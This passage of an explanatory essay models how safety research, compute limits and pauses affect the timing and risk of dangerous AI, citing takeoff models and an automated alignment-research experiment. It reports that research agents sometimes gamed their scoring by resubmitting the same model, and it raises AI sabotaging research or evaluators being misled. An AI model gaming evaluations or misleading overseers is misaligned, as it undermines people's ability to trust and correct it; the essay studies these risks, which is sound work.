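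In the third row, research exactly keeps pace, so the hazard is constant and the probability of catastrophe still climbs towards certainty. It levels off below certainty only if σ is strictly larger than a. The cumulative hazard then approaches a limit of λ₀/(σ − a), with λ₀ measured per year, and in the fourth row the probability never exceeds 16 per cent.

The two levers also reinforce each other on this scale. Capability quadruples every year in the running example, so a hazard that doubles every year is proportional to the square root of capability. A 30 per cent cut in growth lets research that used to keep pace with the danger outpace it. When the index reaches 100, the hazard is 0.37 per cent a month instead of 1 per cent. The probability of a catastrophe by then is 30.4 per cent instead of 32.9, even though getting there takes 17 months longer. The improvement is small because the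 extra months add risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses this form with a hazard that rises much faster. His scenario borrows from AI Futures Project both its risk judgments and its 18-month path to AI that outperforms top experts. Without safety research, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold over the period. If a company devotes its usual 5 per cent of compute to safety, the final hazard is just over a fifth as high, but that is still about 255 times its starting level. If the hazard stayed there, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 70 per cent.

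In Gan's scenario, giving safety research a larger share of compute speeds up safety learning less than proportionally. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute (a company learns from watching its deployed models, for example), and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling the share from the usual 5 per cent to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and giving safety all the compute speeds it up 2.74 times. Keeping the hazard constant without a slowdown would require learning to be about 4.6 times as fast as usual on average, so no division of the compute would be enough.

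These figures assume that safety research reduces the later hazard by about 8 per cent per month, a rate Gan fitted to a forecast. He points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Amodei argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it used to be, which is a reason to expect a higher σ, but he doesn't give a number.

### Research that compounds

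Money and compute for safety research need not stay constant. Suppose its output grows at a rate b, so that it raises the danger level by re^(bt) units a year. By time t the danger level has reached

C* + (r/b)(e^(bt) − 1)

This is also exponential, so the outcome now depends on the two growth rates. If b is smaller than g, capability still reaches the danger level, but later. In the running example, research that initially adds 10 units a year and doubles its output annually delays this by 11.1 months, compared with 2.6 months for constant output. If b equals g, a starting rate of only 1.39 units a year keeps the danger level permanently ahead of the index, because the danger level then always rises at least as fast as the index.

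A growing budget is even more effective in the hazard form, because the proof at the start of the section now works in favour of safety. Safety knowledge grows exponentially while the logarithm of the unprotected hazard grows linearly, so knowledge must overtake it. Suppose the hazard would double every year without research, and research starts at a pace that would on its own halve the hazard every four years, but that pace doubles annually. The hazard peaks after two years at 1.9 times its starting level, returns to that level after 3.4 years, and falls to 1.4 per cent of it after five. The policy can therefore succeed even though the hazard rises for the first two years, provided the peak is survivable.

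However, research output can grow more slowly than the budget. With square-root returns, output only doubles each year when the budget quadruples. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is more pessimistic, because it makes learning depend on safety's share of compute and not on the amount. If the compute stock doubles every six months, a fixed 5 per cent share also doubles in amount, but the rate of learning stays the same. Each halving of the hazard therefore requires more compute than the last, and an exponentially growing budget produces only linear progress. A company could raise the share instead, but a 5 per cent share can double only four times, to 80 per cent.

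The share of compute that actually goes to safety seems small. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labelling, that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team working on this in 2024, and that the press reported the company had not kept its commitment.

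AI could also speed up safety research. Let research output be proportional to C^η, where η sets how strongly AI capability accelerates the work. Since C grows at rate g, output grows at rate ηg. With η at one half, the running example gives the same 11.1 months as a research budget whose output doubles every year. The two cases give different results when a government slows capability growth, because slower AI progress also slows the growth of research that relies on AI.

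One argument holds that slowing down does little for safety, because safety research needs strong AI models to study and to work with. In the growth model, if research output doubles yearly regardless of AI progress, adding a 30 per cent growth cut raises the delay from 11.1 months to 76. If output depends on capability, the combined delay is only 38.7 months. That is still more than 28.1 months, the sum of the two separate delays, because the AI researchers have longer to work at each capability level before the next one arrives. The slowdown would add no safety at each level only if researchers learned all they could from an AI model almost at once.

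### An experiment in automated alignment research

η is therefore important, but there is little direct evidence about it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether frontier models can speed up alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend), as they already speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic reports that AI agents in the project outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

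A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026) gave AI agents ten known failures of language models and asked them to find training methods that reduce each one. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. It then trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again.

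The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. On each test, this is the improvement over the untrained model divided by the largest possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests per failure with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They hid another test from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities or copied good behaviour from a stronger model.

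| Failure | Share of the safety gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Exploiting a proxy for the goal (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
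| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) | 26% |

The best methods also helped on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven failures that the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. The human average understates how well the researchers did, because the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. The researchers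 had to submit their ideas without testing them, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't present the comparison as a direct contest.

The experiment shows that AI can do one kind of safety research cheaply and in large quantities. That supports a higher level of research output, r or σ. It does not show that output grows as AI improves, because almost all the runs used the same model as researcher. To estimate η, someone would have to give successive generations of models the same problems and compare their progress.

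Converting the scores into safety knowledge requires some very strong assumptions, but it indicates the size of the effect. If the ten failures contributed equally to the hazard, and the hazard from each were proportional to the gap that remains, the best methods would leave 41 per cent of the hazard. This adds 0.88 to S, equivalent to halving the hazard a little more than once. That is a one-time gain, whereas a steady σ requires repeated gains of similar proportion, on new models and against whatever failures are left. A score that cannot exceed 100 per cent is poorly suited to detecting those repeated gains.

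A second test is closer to the case that matters, in which today's model has to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. But the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the usual 15 points a year. The safety comparison also covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working on.

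The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. But if more capable research agents become better at misleading their evaluators, measured safety progress could accelerate while actual progress does not.

The experiment also does not compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capability research. The same models accelerate both. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as productive, safety would gain nothing relative to capability, apart from any benefit of having started ahead.

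### Work that needs calendar time

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability as AI takes over more of the research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took minutes. But some failures appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and observing them may take many long runs. Feedback on capability is easier to get.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how such waiting limits the gain. If AI cuts the time for three-quarters of a research project to almost nothing and the remaining quarter takes as long as before, the project runs four times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. In the running example, research output could then rise from 10 units a year to at most 40. Even if it did so on the first day, the delay would be 8.3 months. Research accelerated by AI looks exponential at first, but it becomes linear again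 once waiting takes up most of the time, and capability then overtakes it as before. Running more projects at the same time avoids this only if they do not depend on each other's results.

Gan's scenario has a minimum learning time for a similar reason. To bring the most capable model under the risk limit he considers, safety knowledge has to cut that model's hazard by a factor of 57. With all compute devoted to safety research, this takes at least 17.2 months, nearly as long as the whole period of development at full speed. Pausing at a different moment or changing the order of the research can't shorten this minimum. If research were half as productive as he assumes, the minimum would be 34 months.

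Some safety work isn't technical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better machine learning alone cannot keep criminals away from powerful systems or produce a US-China agreement that makes a preventive war less likely. These tasks depend on legislation, public debate and institutions, which move at their own pace. In the model, this part of r stays linear even if AI transforms the rest, and a slowdown helps it directly.

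That assumes somebody does the work. If nobody does, r is zero and the extra years add nothing to the danger level. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) expresses hope that alignment will continue to improve, but says society is unprepared for AI and not visibly preparing. It calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, but expresses doubt that a pause is feasible and that governments would use the time well.

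### Safety work that speeds up capability

Safety research may also raise the growth rate, g. Methods that make a model follow its developers' intentions more reliably can make it a better product and research assistant. In the running example, if research that adds 10 units a year also raises the growth rate by more than 6.2 per cent, the danger level arrives earlier than it would have with no safety research.

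The methods in the automated research experiment were more likely to make a model slightly worse than to speed up AI progress. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten, and mathematics scores did for seven. The check on general abilities was also loose enough to miss a fall of about 11 points. But the agents were choosing methods for their safety scores, and the result is weak evidence about other research, such as work on how models function internally.

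Gan tests how much this kind of spillover matters to a regulator who must fix the division of compute in advance. He compares the fixed rule with the one the regulator would have chosen knowing how safety research works. When safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at his main budget. When it might, the difference rises to 5.9 points. Somewhat surprisingly, a regulator who knew about the spillover would assign even more compute to safety. This is because Gan's regulator limits both delay and the loss of services to customers, and safety work that also advances capability causes less of either.

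If a regulator mainly wants to slow capability growth, the same spillover creates a loophole, because a company could meet a safety quota with research that mainly improves its products. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, because they differ in what the results are good for, not in how the chips are used.

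## When growth is not exponential: feedback and limits

In the models so far, only policy could change the growth rate. In practice, it might also rise because AI systems help build their successors, or fall because chips, money or ideas run short. With this feedback, safety research is even less effective than in the exponential model. If growth instead levels off at a low enough ceiling, safety research becomes the most effective policy.

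### Two other curves

Feedback needs one extra parameter:

dC/dt = aC^(1+β)

The growth rate is now aC^β, so it rises with capability whenever β is positive. (This β is unrelated to the one in Whitfill and colleagues' model.) Collecting the C terms on one side and integrating from a starting value of 1 gives the date at which the index reaches the danger level:

T = (1 − C*^(−β))/(aβ)

If a is 1.386, so that the running example starts at its usual growth rate, and β is 0.2, the index reaches 100 in 2.17 years instead of 3.32. By then it is doubling every 2.4 months. The same equation predicts infinite capability after 3.6 years, so it must stop applying before then.

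For limits, the usual choice is the logistic curve:

dC/dt = aC(1 − C/K)

K is a ceiling. While C is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As C approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. With a ceiling of 150, the index reaches 100 in 4.11 years.

| | Exponential | Feedback (β = 0.2) | Ceiling of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years to the danger level without a policy | 3.32 | 2.17 | 4.11 |
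| Delay if research adds 10 units a year | 2.6 months | 0.7 months | Never reaches the danger level |
| Delay from a 30% cut in a | 17.1 months | 11.2 months | 21.1 months |
| Delay if the index starts ten times lower | 19.9 months | 25.3 months | 20.0 months |

Safety research delays the danger by different amounts under the three curves because the index passes the danger level at different speeds. At that level, 100, the index rises by 139 units a year in the exponential model, 348 with feedback and 46 under the ceiling. Feedback also leaves researchers less time to work. Letting AI speed up the safety research doesn't help much. If research output rises with the square root of capability, the delay is 2.1 months with feedback, compared with 11.1 months in the exponential model.

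With the ceiling, raising the danger level by 10 units a year brings it to 150 after five years, and the index can't rise high enough to reach it. Any rate above about 7.5 units a year is enough to keep the index below the danger level. But this result depends on the ceiling being only slightly above the initial danger level. With a ceiling of 1,000, raising the danger level by 10 units a year delays the crossing by about three months.

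With feedback, a lower starting level gains more time than in the exponential model because it also slows later growth. Early cuts therefore gain more time than late ones. A tenfold cut in capability when the index is at 50 gains only 11.6 months with feedback, whereas in the exponential model it gains 19.9 months whenever it happens. Waiting is also riskier with feedback. A regulator who acts when the index reaches 50 has 2.6 months left, compared with six months in the exponential model and a year under the ceiling.

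The three curves look much the same early on. After six months, the index is 2.1 with feedback and about 2.0 on the other two curves. After a year, it is 5.1 with feedback and 4.0 and 3.9 on the others, differences that a noisy measure of capability could easily hide. Modellers therefore rely heavily on theories of where progress comes from.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Tom Davidson built one of the early formal models of this feedback for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023. He measured progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which he split into software quality, hardware performance per dollar and dollars spent. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute, though he considered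 anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

The feedback arises because AI takes over more of the tasks in software and hardware research as effective compute grows. If AI can do half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. AI workers are plentiful, so the automated half also gets done far more thoroughly, but the human half still limits total output. Davidson's best guess is that the total gain could not exceed eightfold. More generally, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

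With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. Across a wide range of inputs, the median is about three years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs.

Compute partly limits research in this model. Some research tasks consist of running experiments on chips, and neither people nor AI systems can replace the chips in those tasks. A shortage of chips could therefore slow research even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

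Davidson also estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research went with about 1.25 doublings of software quality. He describes the spending data as shaky, but the ratio became central to the later debate.

### Forethought's r

The research organisation Forethought calls this ratio r: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To connect it with the feedback equation, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so let research effort per year be proportional to C. Let Q be the cumulative effort, so that C is proportional to Q^r. Differentiating gives

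dC/dt ∝ Q^(r−1) × C

Q is proportional to C^(1/r), so the right-hand side is proportional to C^(2−1/r). Comparing exponents with the feedback equation gives β = 1 − 1/r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows without reaching a ceiling if r is below 1. Davidson's value of r, 1.25, gives β = 0.2, the value in the running example.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to a first doubling that takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days; if r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even when r is 0.7 and progress slows, software improves about 30-fold within a year, which Forethought compares to today's pace of AI progress. A government that froze the supply of chips once AI could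 do all AI research might therefore still see a year of progress at roughly the current speed, starting from far more capable systems.

Analysts estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Forethought adjusts upwards because efficiency figures miss new capabilities and improvements made after initial training. Its best guess is 1 to 4.

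All those data come from periods when researchers had more compute every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate for a world with constant hardware to between 0.5 and 2, which straddles the threshold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2.

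A limit on compute might then lower r as well as slowing growth at a given level. If it lowered r from 1.25 to 0.83 and left the starting growth rate unchanged, the running example would reach the danger level after 5.45 years instead of 2.17. That delay is longer than any in the table above, except where the index never reaches the danger level. Nobody has shown that a limit would lower r, but the possibility makes r relevant to policy as well as to forecasting.

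Those who expect acceleration on fixed hardware argue that AI researchers would find ways around the shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Developers can also infer a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Plentiful AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, or stop an experiment as soon as the result is clear.

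Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the first two of these workarounds as the deciding issue. If the most important algorithms show their benefits only at large scale, small experiments won't find them, and acceleration from software alone becomes less likely. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggest that this may be the case. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out software-only acceleration by assumption.

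Training time is a separate obstacle. If each generation of models needs months of training before it can work on the next, progress can't double every few days. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI research through three stages. It starts by extrapolating METR's time horizons to an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once its taste matches the best human researcher's, AI can do all AI research, and in the third stage it improves itself.

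Compute for experiments limits research more in this model than in the other two. Automated coding speeds up the writing of experiments, but the company still has to run them, so more coding labour eventually stops helping. In the model, extra coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than about 15-fold. Research taste can get round this bottleneck by increasing how much the company learns from each experiment.

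AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in research taste could sustain an acceleration without more compute or better coding. In its median case they can't, because each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20 per cent longer than the last. But in 38 per cent of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Only some of the parameters come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

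Loosely treating those lengthening doublings as doublings of capability gives a β of about −0.26. The running example then reaches 100 after 6.5 years. Safety research that adds 10 units a year delays this by 18.5 months, compared with 15 months from starting ten times lower. A 30 per cent cut in *a* still gives the longest delay, 33 months. So if growth slows enough, safety research can cause a longer delay than a large one-off cut, even without a ceiling.

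The group's forecasts show how sensitive such models are to diminishing returns. In its previous model, the group implicitly assumed that software progress would not get harder. Its median forecast for superhuman coding has since moved five years later, and about two of those years come from correcting this assumption and lowering its estimates of how much early AI systems help researchers.

### Ten times less compute

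In July 2026, a modeller used a modified AI Futures Model to calculate how much slower progress would be if an AI company lost 90% of its research compute. The calculation compares two companies whose compute stops growing when AI reaches a capability milestone. One of them also loses 90% of its compute then, and cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in equal proportion. The slowdown is the ratio of the times the two companies take to reach a later milestone.

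The usual formula, in which effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by a stock of training compute, misestimates the delay from a sudden cut in compute. Dividing the stock by ten overstates the delay because it makes the best model instantly worse, although the company still has that model and can keep improving it. The running example's tenfold lower start has the same flaw. Leaving the stock intact understates the delay because each new algorithm then immediately raises the value of all past training, whereas in reality a company has to use compute to turn a new algorithm into a better model.

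The modified model instead applies algorithms only to new training. Let E be the effective compute accumulated in the best model, F the training compute used per year and A algorithmic efficiency:

dE/dt = A × F

The growth rate of capability is g = AF/E. When F falls to a tenth, g falls to a tenth on the same day, but E does not fall. Differentiating g gives

dg/dt = g(g_A + g_F − g)

Here g_A and g_F are the growth rates of algorithms and training compute. Freezing compute sets g_F to zero, so the growth rate of capability recovers from the initial shock until it matches g_A, which is lower than before because the company runs fewer experiments.

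Algorithms follow the rule

g_A = R/A^φ

where R is research effort and φ measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose the cut divides research effort by k, and let N be the eventual slowdown. When both companies have settled into steady growth and have the same E, the relation g = AF/E must hold for each of them. The company with a tenth of the compute is growing N times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10/N times better than the other company's. Better algorithms are also harder to improve, and including this gives

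N = k(10/N)^φ

Solving for N:

N = k^(1/(1+φ)) × 10^(φ/(1+φ))

The slowdown, N, is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the loss in research effort, k, and the full tenfold loss in compute. If algorithms are easy to improve, φ is close to zero and N is close to k. If they are very hard to improve, the company can't make up for its missing compute and N approaches 10. For example, AI Futures Project estimates that having ten times as much experimental compute multiplies today's research effort by about 2.5. With k at 2.5, N is 5.0 if φ is 1 and 6.3 if φ is 2.

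Simulations across the model's full range of parameters give a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the cut happens two years before the Automated Coder, the median is about five. With the parameters at their medians, the slowdown ranges only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the capability level at which the cut happens. Uncertainty about the current pace of software progress causes most of the spread. The model's estimate of how strongly research responds to experimental compute also matters, and it comes from polling AI researchers.

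The sixfold slowdown is relative to a company whose compute is frozen, so the slowdown relative to business as usual would be larger. If the milestones were two years apart on frozen compute, they would be about 12 years apart on a tenth of it. The model may understate the effect because it treats AI progress as one continuous training run, whereas real developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips. It could also overstate the effect, because it assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same proportion throughout a tenfold cut. That may not be true today, when people still do much of the work.

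The calculation also shows why the running example can rank a deep cut in compute too low. In the feedback model, starting ten times lower adds 25.3 months to the 2.17 years it takes to reach the danger level, which roughly doubles the time. A permanent sixfold reduction in *a* would instead stretch the 2.17 years to 13 years.

### A halt to compute growth in 2027

A less drastic policy leaves existing compute in place but stops its growth. In a run of the AI Futures Model with parameter values chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 without this policy. Superintelligence, defined in the model as AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, follows 1.33 years later. If experimental and training compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five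 years more.

Progress towards the Automated Coder is therefore about four times slower. The growth accounting used for compute governance would give a factor of two if compute supplied half of all progress and algorithms were unaffected. The other factor of two comes from slower research. In the model, experimental compute currently grows about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, with both slowing by 2030. When each is weighted by how much it contributes, compute provides about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort. Without that contribution, the growth rate of software gradually falls towards 30 per cent of what it would have been, and averages about half of what it would have been over the first 12 years.

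Because software slows gradually, the date of the halt matters enormously.

| Compute stops growing at | Automated Coder arrives in | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No halt | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| The start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| The start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Waiting two years to halt reduces the delay to the Automated Coder from about nine years to one. In the growth-accounting version of the running example, the same wait reduces the delay only from 3.32 years to 1.32. But after the 2029 halt, the step to superintelligence still takes three times as long as it would have without the halt, at a point when AI could do much of the safety research. If that period matters more than the years before it, as AI Futures Project argues, looking only at the Automated Coder's date understates the value of a late halt.

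The 2039 date comes from one set of parameters, so it is not a forecast with known error bars. The explanation above leaves out automation, which would weaken the effect of a halt by letting AI labour replace some of the lost growth. Growing dependence on scarce experiments would strengthen the effect again. The model also omits automated hardware research, so it probably understates how fast progress would be without a halt.

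### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. AI clearly helps with AI research, but that alone doesn't meet the definition. Even full automation doesn't guarantee such acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

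In their test, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort and plays the same role as r. The second is u, the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, which they estimate at 6.5, is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by one.

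Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. The condition becomes

1 × u × 6.5 > 1

so u has to be above about 15 per cent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Switching between them would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

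To estimate the actual value, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the threshold, and passing it would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They also think the reported figure is very likely too high, and that engineers' productivity overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs compute.

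But the result depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would pass. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The test will therefore be inconclusive until companies publish better figures on what they spend and what they gain from it.

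The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest value may well be higher. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October is stronger evidence that the growth rate is rising. But it does not show that the rise would continue with constant inputs, because Anthropic's inputs were not constant. Some inputs can't keep growing as they have. For example, OpenAI's share for internal coding must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow 100-fold, and it can't grow that much again.

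Feedback could also run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a training process has two parts that each use compute, and AI improves only one of them. If both parts use the same amount at the start, reducing one to nothing only doubles overall efficiency. During this temporary speed-up, the data would resemble the feedback curve with a positive β. In the running example, the danger level would arrive at most six months earlier, and growth would then return to its old rate. AI is probably most helpful where results are easy to check, as in making software run faster, but some of those tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

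An acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI improving rapidly at coding and optimisation but not at work that needs judgment. AI might then take longer to reach the danger level for threats that depend on judgment, but not necessarily for cyberattacks, which may need little more than coding and optimisation.

Compute governance also acts on an economic feedback loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which developers spend on chips and data that make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can help push progress past the threshold even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. A cap on compute would stop most of the economic loop but leave the loop through algorithms, for which r matters most.

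### How close the limits are

The case for slower growth is mostly about inputs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and see the returns before paying for the next step. Since larger projects take longer to complete, each step takes longer than the last. Local opposition is also an obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. Kokotajlo has suggested that part of the recent speed-up came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. Companies can't keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute.

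None of this amounts to a ceiling, because slower growth in compute only delays the danger level. Nor does a slowdown show up in the latest readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizons. (Scores on individual benchmarks do level off near 100 per cent, but that is a limit of the test.)

There must be some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips, and r would fall to zero as developers approached it. Forethought estimates that efficiency could still improve by six to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. The estimate involves a lot of guesswork, but even its lower end is a factor of a million. In the logistic model, the success of a modest research programme depends on the ceiling being only 1.5 times higher than the danger level, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the danger level lies near the point of full automation.

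If growth has no naturally low ceiling, a policy could try to create one. If the ceiling in the running example were proportional to available compute, permanently cutting compute by one-third would lower the ceiling from 150 to 100, and the index would approach the danger level but never reach it. As with any cap on compute, though, better algorithms would gradually undo the effect.

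## Ranking policies by danger and cost

The delay to a single milestone can understate what a policy gains, as the 2029 halt in the AI Futures Model illustrated. Measuring policies by delay also gives every month equal weight, regardless of how capable AI is at the time, what people do with the month, or what it costs them.

### Equal delays, unequal results

Three policies in the running example each delay the danger level by 17.1 months: a pause at the start, a 30 per cent cut in growth, and a pause when the index reaches 50. To compare their danger, suppose that the hazard is proportional to the index and would be 10 per cent a month at an index of 100 without safety research, which halves the hazard every year. To compare their cost, suppose that AI services are worth the square root of the index at any moment. The table counts services over 4.75 years, by which time the index has reached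 100 under every policy. The index is held at 100 once it gets there.

| Policy | Index after 3.32 years | Months spent between 50 and 100 | Services lost | Probability of catastrophe before 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 6 | 0% | 14% |
| Pause at the start | 14 | 6 | 47% | 7% |
| Growth falls by 30% | 25 | 8.6 | 32% | 11% |
| Pause at 50 | 50 | 23.1 | 15% | 18% |

Ranking policies by capability at a fixed date is useful to anyone preparing for a particular year, and it requires no assumptions about danger. But the pause at 50 raises the probability of catastrophe, and this ranking makes it look like an improvement because the pause halves the index at 3.32 years. The pause raises the risk because it keeps a fairly dangerous system in use for another 17 months, when most of the growth that new safety knowledge could have made safer has already happened.

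Cumulative hazard is closer to what pacing is meant to reduce, but calculating it requires assumptions about how danger rises with capability and how quickly research lowers that danger. If safety research were much more productive at a capability of 50 than at 1, the late pause would look better than it does here.

People also lose three times as much in services under the early pause as under the late one, because the early pause postpones every later improvement while the late pause withholds only the last doubling. A fair comparison holds this loss equal across policies. If people will give up 15 per cent of services, the pause at the start can last 5.6 months and leaves an 11.1 per cent probability of catastrophe. A 17 per cent growth cut gives up the same amount and leaves a 12.8 per cent probability. The early pause is still safer, but its advantage over the growth cut shrinks from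 4.5 percentage points in the table to 1.7, because most of that advantage came from giving up more services.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The proposals that policymakers might actually use differ in the same ways. AI Futures Project describes four and suggests starting with the simplest, then moving towards better ones that are harder to run.

The simplest policy is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

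Another option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that auditors would not have to distinguish it from capability research. A company that used the safety compute to improve its products would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. However, researchers may avoid using the company's real methods in published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start the safety share at about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

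Instead of setting minimum shares, a government could require companies to do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, such as at least nine months earlier. This lag weakens the feedback from better AI to faster research, so it has the largest effect if that feedback is strong. It also delays when an AI system could sabotage the research or shape its successor's goals.

The group prefers a cap on assessed risk, such as 1 per cent a month for each company. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk of a company's plans. Companies could then meet the cap in whatever way was cheapest, by slowing down, withdrawing a misbehaving model or using a less efficient but safer design. But the assessments would be subjective. Companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and a government could use the system against a company it disliked.

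AI Futures Project prefers the cap partly because a constant compute share adds most of its extra months at low capability, and the group values later months more. It makes the same criticism of the lag, although its projections show the lag slowing progress more at high capability than minimum shares do.

### The arrival date in Gan's model

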